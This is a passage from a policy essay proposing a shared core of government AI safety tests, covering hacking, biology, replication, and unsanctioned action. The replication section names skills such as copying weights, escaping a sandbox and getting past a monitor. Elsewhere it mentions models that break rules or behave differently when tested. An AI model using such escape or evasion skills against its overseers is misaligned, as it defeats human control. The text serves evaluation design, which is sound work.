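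Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a "common foundation for AI safety", including common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked member states to develop a framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted comparable evaluations and unified terminology, but said no single model of managing AI risk would suit every country (Tan, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). A small shared set of tests would be compatible with that view, since each government could keep its own tests alongside it.

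Testing bodies have been more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't trying to mandate requirements. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany decided in June to create its own AI security institute, which will work with other countries towards common standards. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) sees a consensus emerging across jurisdictions that today's evaluations fall short, though this doesn't mean governments agree on which tests to run together.

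### Three rules for choosing the contents

The subjects in the Paris Call are broad, so governments would still have to choose specific capabilities to test. They could choose the dangers that all of them already name, those that would do the most harm across borders, or those that testers can measure reliably without revealing secrets. The table below applies each rule to the eleven capabilities in the coverage table. The results are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

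| Capability | All four large governments name it | Severe harm across borders | Measurable without revealing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | In | In | In |
| Biological | In | In | Out |
| Chemical | In | Out | Out |
| Radiological and nuclear | Out | In | Out |
| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | Out | In | In |
| Automation of AI research | Out | In | Partly |
| Unsanctioned action and deception | Partly | In | Partly |
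| Manipulation | Out | Out | Partly |
| Fraud and other crime | Out | Out | Partly |
| Foreign influence and hidden backdoors | Out | Out | Partly |
| Failures in languages other than English | Out | Out | In |

Including only the risks that every government names would be politically easier, because no government would have to add to its list. But it would let the government with the shortest list limit the shared set. Hacking, biology and chemistry are the only risks that the United States, Britain, the EU and China all fully name. If the United States also fully named replication, unsanctioned action, manipulation and automated AI research, the set would grow from three risks to seven, even though the dangers had not changed.

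Under the rule on cross-border harm, the shared set includes a capability if a single failure or misuse could seriously hurt people in countries that had no control over the model. Nuclear weapons qualify, and so does automated AI research, since a sudden acceleration of research in one country would affect every other. The rule excludes chemical weapons because their effects are mostly local, and fraud because each case does much less damage, even though fraud crosses borders every day. This rule comes closest to the reason for having shared tests. But it depends on judgements about events that haven't happened, and a small country that loses a large share of its income to online scams might reasonably include fraud.

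The measurement rule favours hacking, replication and language failures, for which institutes already have tasks they can publish. It excludes questions about pathogens or nuclear material. Several other dangers partly meet it. Testers can measure political slant, for example, but have no reliable way to find a hidden backdoor. If used alone, the rule would repeat the bias towards whatever a computer can score.

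Only hacking meets all three rules, and governments already test it more than anything else, so a set limited to hacking would add little. A more useful set would also include biology and replication, which each meet two rules, and unsanctioned action, which meets one fully and the other two partly. Chemistry meets only the first rule, but adding it would take little extra work because it can use the same protocol and secure facilities as biology.

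Automated AI research is the hardest capability to leave out, but a good test would need company records that no government appears to have. An institute could still run an experimental test each year and add it to the shared set once there was evidence that it worked. Language failures don't need a separate test, because evaluators could repeat a sample of every other test in a few languages.

### A candidate core

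No government or institute has proposed the core below, although it draws heavily on tests they have already built. With every result, testers would report the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, which tools it had, the compute budget for each attempt, the number of attempts and the margin of error. A new version of a model would always require a new test. Other changes could also make an old result unreliable, and which changes matter depends on the capability.

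| Capability | Kind of test | What governments share | Additional reporting | Reasons to retest the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Known software flaws and simulated networks | Method, software, most tasks and all results | Steps completed, initial access, any defenders | Better agent tools or much cheaper computing |
| Biological and chemical | Private questions, with occasional uplift trials on harmless tasks | Method and calibrated results | Expert scores, access to search and specialised models | Published weights or a powerful new design tool |
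| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | Separate skills, followed by a complete attempt | Method, software, most tasks and all results | Result for each skill, monitor used, number of connected agents | Wider permissions or a different sandbox |
| Unsanctioned action | Simulated jobs in which breaking the rules would help | Method, outlines of scenarios and rates | Number of runs and incidents, remarks about being tested | A real incident, further training or new standing instructions |

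For hacking, the institutes could begin with ExploitBench and The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Britain and the United States used to test Kimi K3. They would test each model with its safeguards off and at two token limits, perhaps 10 million and 100 million per attempt, to represent poor and well-funded attackers. They would publish most tasks but keep one network private to check whether a model had learned the public ones in training.

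Ten attempts on the network are too few to estimate a model's success rate well. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which leaves a wide range of possible true rates. Four successes in 40 attempts would give a much narrower range, roughly 3% to 24%. At 100 million tokens each, 40 attempts would cost about $14,000 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's list price, which most institutes could afford for a few important models a year.

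For biology and chemistry, each participating institute would write its own questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, and experts would answer the same questions for comparison. Models would again have their safeguards off, and in half the runs they could use search and a specialised biological or chemical model. Uplift trials are too slow to repeat for every model, so one institute might run a trial every year or two, using harmless procedures, to check whether the models that score well on the questions also help people most. If they don't, the institutes would need to replace the questions.

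If a developer publishes the weights of a model that evaluators had tested only as a closed service, the institutes should test it again with the safeguards removed and with some fine-tuning on relevant material. They would need to do this on secure computers and destroy the modified model afterwards.

AISI's published benchmarks would be a good starting point for testing replication. Institutes would report each skill separately, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and getting out of a sandbox, and then let the model attempt the whole sequence. A model's success at getting past a monitor depends heavily on the monitor, so all institutes would need to use the same one for the core tests. They could share sandbox tasks based on flaws that the software's maintainers have already fixed, but tasks based on unfixed flaws should stay private until then because they would give attackers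 a working method of escape. One part of the test should use connected agents, since the attack on Hugging Face showed how much they can achieve together.

Unsanctioned action needs a different set-up because it is a tendency rather than a skill. Evaluators should test the model as people use it, with its normal safeguards and instructions. A scenario might give an agent a coding task that it can't finish honestly, along with a password it has no permission to use. Institutes would share the outlines of such scenarios but each write their own details, because a model trained on the exact scenario might behave well only in that scenario.

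These tests need many runs. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and a company that ran the model a million times a day might see 10,000 incidents a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs. Evaluators would also report how often the model's output mentioned that it was being tested. If that happened in half the runs, a low rate of misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

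### Comparing scores from secret questions

Two institutes can compare results without exchanging their questions if they agree on three things in advance.

The institutes need a common protocol that fixes the instructions, tools, budget and scoring rules, because the Network's 2024 pilot showed how much a score can depend on the prompt. They also need question sets of similar difficulty. Each institute could write its questions to the same plan, with the same share on each subject and the same level of expertise, and test them on the same experts or models.

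The sets will still differ, so both institutes also test a public reference model. This should be an open-weight model that never changes and that each institute can run on its own computers, so no developer sees the questions. Suppose institutes A and B each have 200 secret questions and get these invented results:

| | A's questions | B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 41% |
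| New model | 62% | 54% |
| New model's odds of success, relative to the reference model | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The new model's raw scores on the two institutes' questions differ by eight points, so the institutes might disagree about whether it is dangerous. But the reference model also did worse on B's questions, so those questions were probably harder. On A's questions, the new model's odds of success (right answers for each wrong one) are 62/38, or about 1.6, and the reference model's are 1, a ratio of about 1.6. On B's questions, the odds are about 1.17 and 0.69, a ratio of about 1.7. The two institutes' results therefore agree closely on how much better the new model is than the reference model.

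That agreement is partly luck. With only 200 questions, A's ratio could plausibly lie between 1.1 and 2.4, if the two models' scores vary independently. A single reference model also can't show whether the two sets are equally hard for much stronger models. Several reference models with different abilities would help, and institutes would have to add newer ones as the old ones fell too far behind. They would run the old and new reference models together during each change so that results from different years stayed comparable.

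For weapons, the institutes could publish the ratio and keep the raw scores secret. An outsider would learn that a new model was much more capable than the reference model, but not how well either could answer questions about nerve agents. The Canadian institute argues for selective disclosure in a paper that UK AISI summarises, and this method fits that argument because evaluators could explain how they tested while keeping the questions private.

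### The OECD's precedent for chemicals

Governments already accept one another's safety tests on chemicals. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, regulators in the other members must accept the data for their own assessments. National authorities inspect the laboratories and audit their studies. Countries outside the OECD can join, as India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore have.

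The rule saves companies from paying for the same test in every country and spares many laboratory animals. It covers only the data and leaves the decision to each government, so one can ban a pesticide that another allows based on the same study. A shared set of AI tests could work the same way, which would fit the division Adan and colleagues suggested between measuring a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. Europe's Code already provides a small opening for this, since it could bring the Network's findings into developers' risk assessments.

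However, chemicals are much easier to test than AI models. Benzene is the same substance in Tokyo and Berlin, and will be the same in ten years. An AI model's abilities depend on its version, tools and budget, and evaluators often discover new ways to elicit more of them. Some models also appear to behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that chemicals don't pose.

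The institutions differ too. The OECD's guidelines are public, so anyone can check whether a laboratory followed them, but an inspector would need security clearance to check a secret test for weapons capabilities. A regulator can usually obtain a sample of a chemical, whereas the developer controls access to a closed AI model. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the chemical industry's inspection system, though the AI Office's proposed scoring system comes closest.

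It would make sense for governments to accept each other's results first on hacking tests with published tasks and software, because a second institute could repeat a sample of the runs. A government has less reason to accept a foreign result on biological weapons when it can't see the questions, even if a reference model makes the scores comparable.

### Leaks and training to the test

The more people who hold a secret test, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each of ten institutes has a 1% chance of losing control of its questions each year. If all ten hold the same set, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that they all have to replace it. If they hold separate sets, a leak at one institute leaves the other nine with usable tests.

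Separate test sets help protect the measurements but do less to protect the public, because ten collections of good questions about pathogens would contain more dangerous material than one, and someone would have to guard each of them. Two or three well-secured institutes would be enough for biology and chemistry. The other institutes could check the protocol, run the public parts of the core and receive the results.

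Developers may also train on a test, deliberately or because its questions have reached the internet. Private sets help detect this. If a new model's odds were 1.6 times the reference model's on two sets but six times on a third, the institute that holds the third set should suspect a leak. CAISI saw a similar gap between GLM-5.2's results on public and private coding tests. Writing new questions each year would further reduce the problem.

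Keeping test questions private works less well when testing for unsanctioned action. A developer can train a model to behave in situations that look like tests without seeing the actual test scenarios, and the model may still break rules once deployed. Institutes should therefore compare test results with incidents from real use. If a model passes a test but keeps causing incidents, the test is wrong. The Paris Call could help, because its signatories also promised to share timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents.

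### The danger of a common blind spot

The best argument against a large common set of tests is that shared tests could enlarge the blind spots institutes already have in common, especially if the agreed protocol gave every model poor tools.

Keeping the core small would limit the damage. An institute might spend a quarter of its testing budget on the core and the rest on methods it chooses. In each round, one institute could also try to beat the common protocol by spending several extra weeks on elicitation. If it raised a model's score substantially, the others would know that their results were too low and could revise the protocol. They shouldn't change it too often, because comparisons over time require some parts to stay fixed.

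The shared set of tests shouldn't be treated as a pass certificate. Otherwise, a developer could announce that its model had passed the international tests, even though they didn't cover nuclear weapons, persuasion or automated research. Publishing scores without an overall pass mark would make this harder, but companies might still try.

### Unequal access to models

An institute needs access to a model to run the core tests on it. Even AISI's early access has been under threat, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November. Institutes in smaller countries have less to offer a developer and would usually get access later or not at all. The Paris Call does little to change this, because developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company that doesn't want a particular tester can argue that the evaluation isn't appropriate.

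Sharing results would solve part of the problem. If Britain tested a closed model under the common protocol, Kenya could use the result without needing access to the model. To check Britain's work, Kenya could run the same public tasks on the reference model and compare scores. It could also test the version of the closed model sold to the public. Either check would be better than relying entirely on trust, though neither would reveal a mistake that affected only the pre-release version.

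Developers might respond by giving less to institutes that share, as Adan, Guest and Araujo feared. Governments have some leverage if they act together. allAfrica reports that Macron, in a video message to the Barbados summit, argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to get access to markets. Developers could easily ignore a condition imposed by one small country, but losing access to several large markets could be expensive.

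A lack of computing power is the other obstacle. According to Xinhua, participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Such a pool could run open-weight models for several countries that have evaluators but no suitable computers. It would not help with closed models, which run on their developers' own systems.

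### The United States and China

The strongest models come from the United States and many of the best open ones from China, so a shared set of tests that left out either country would have a large gap. The two governments disagree about international rules. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States completely opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the Security Council the next day, the United States again rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

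Yet Washington is willing to talk to Beijing directly. Later that week, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The official wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits but doesn't mention testing. Still, two governments that want to discuss an incident will need a common way to describe what the AI system did and how capable it was.

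Shared tests have the best political prospects in biology. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. The statement calls for joint international efforts to assess emerging biological risks, including those that involve AI. It also calls for technical guardrails on AI tools for biology and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them.

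The two organisations had taken part in Track II talks, unofficial discussions between experts, so the result doesn't bind either government. The statement doesn't propose testing any AI model. It is good evidence that American and Chinese biosecurity experts see the same danger, but it gives little reason to think their governments would share test results. Its focus on terrorists and other non-state actors makes cooperation easier, because neither government has to accuse the other of planning an attack.

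Hacking tests are the easiest to share, but each country suspects the other of hacking it, and both have reason to hide how good their best models are. Biology is a better subject for political cooperation, although its test questions are the most dangerous to exchange.

The two countries could avoid this problem at first by testing in parallel. CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested American models with the same Inspect software that CAISI and AISI use. If both ran the published hacking tasks on the same open reference model and published the scores, each could see whether the other's methods were sound. This wouldn't require a treaty or any exchange of secrets. If each side kept its best elicitation methods to itself, the published scores would understate what the models can do, but in roughly the same way for everyone.

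American participation would probably depend on how the shared tests were described. The Trump administration objects to international control of AI, but it kept its testing centre in a network devoted to measurement. In October, AISI said it had worked with CAISSI over the previous three years. A common reporting format would be much easier to present as technical cooperation than a common threshold at which governments had to act.

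### What governments could do within a year

Support for the Paris Call has grown quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the first day. The Dutch government's list the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 leaders. The text was also still changing, as the Dutch version adds verification to the Canadian version's list of areas that need "tangible and immediate results".

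Four of the Network's ten members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, were on the Dutch list, which would be enough to begin. Britain has most of the tests, France contributed a hacking benchmark to an earlier exercise, and the Call already names the Network as a body that could make results more comparable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI also signed, so the institutes could ask them to cooperate with a trial of the core. Signing a general statement is much easier than handing over an unreleased model, so the trial would show which companies were willing to act on what they signed.

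The UN has wider membership but less technical capacity. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight as a possible starting point. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres repeated the idea at the Security Council on 24 November and asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year deadline.

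The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures in September. But a UN negotiation that needs American consent is unlikely to produce detailed weapons tests in a year. Negotiators could more realistically agree on terms, a format for reporting results and help for countries that want to test models in their own languages. A UN scientific panel recommended such testing in November, because models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

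Britain wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 meeting of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). By then, a few institutes could have agreed on a reporting format, chosen a reference model and published comparable hacking and replication results for it. Two or three close allies could have tried the calibration method on their secret biology questions. A common threshold for stopping a release would take longer, because governments would first have to agree on how much risk to accept and what to do if a company refused to comply.
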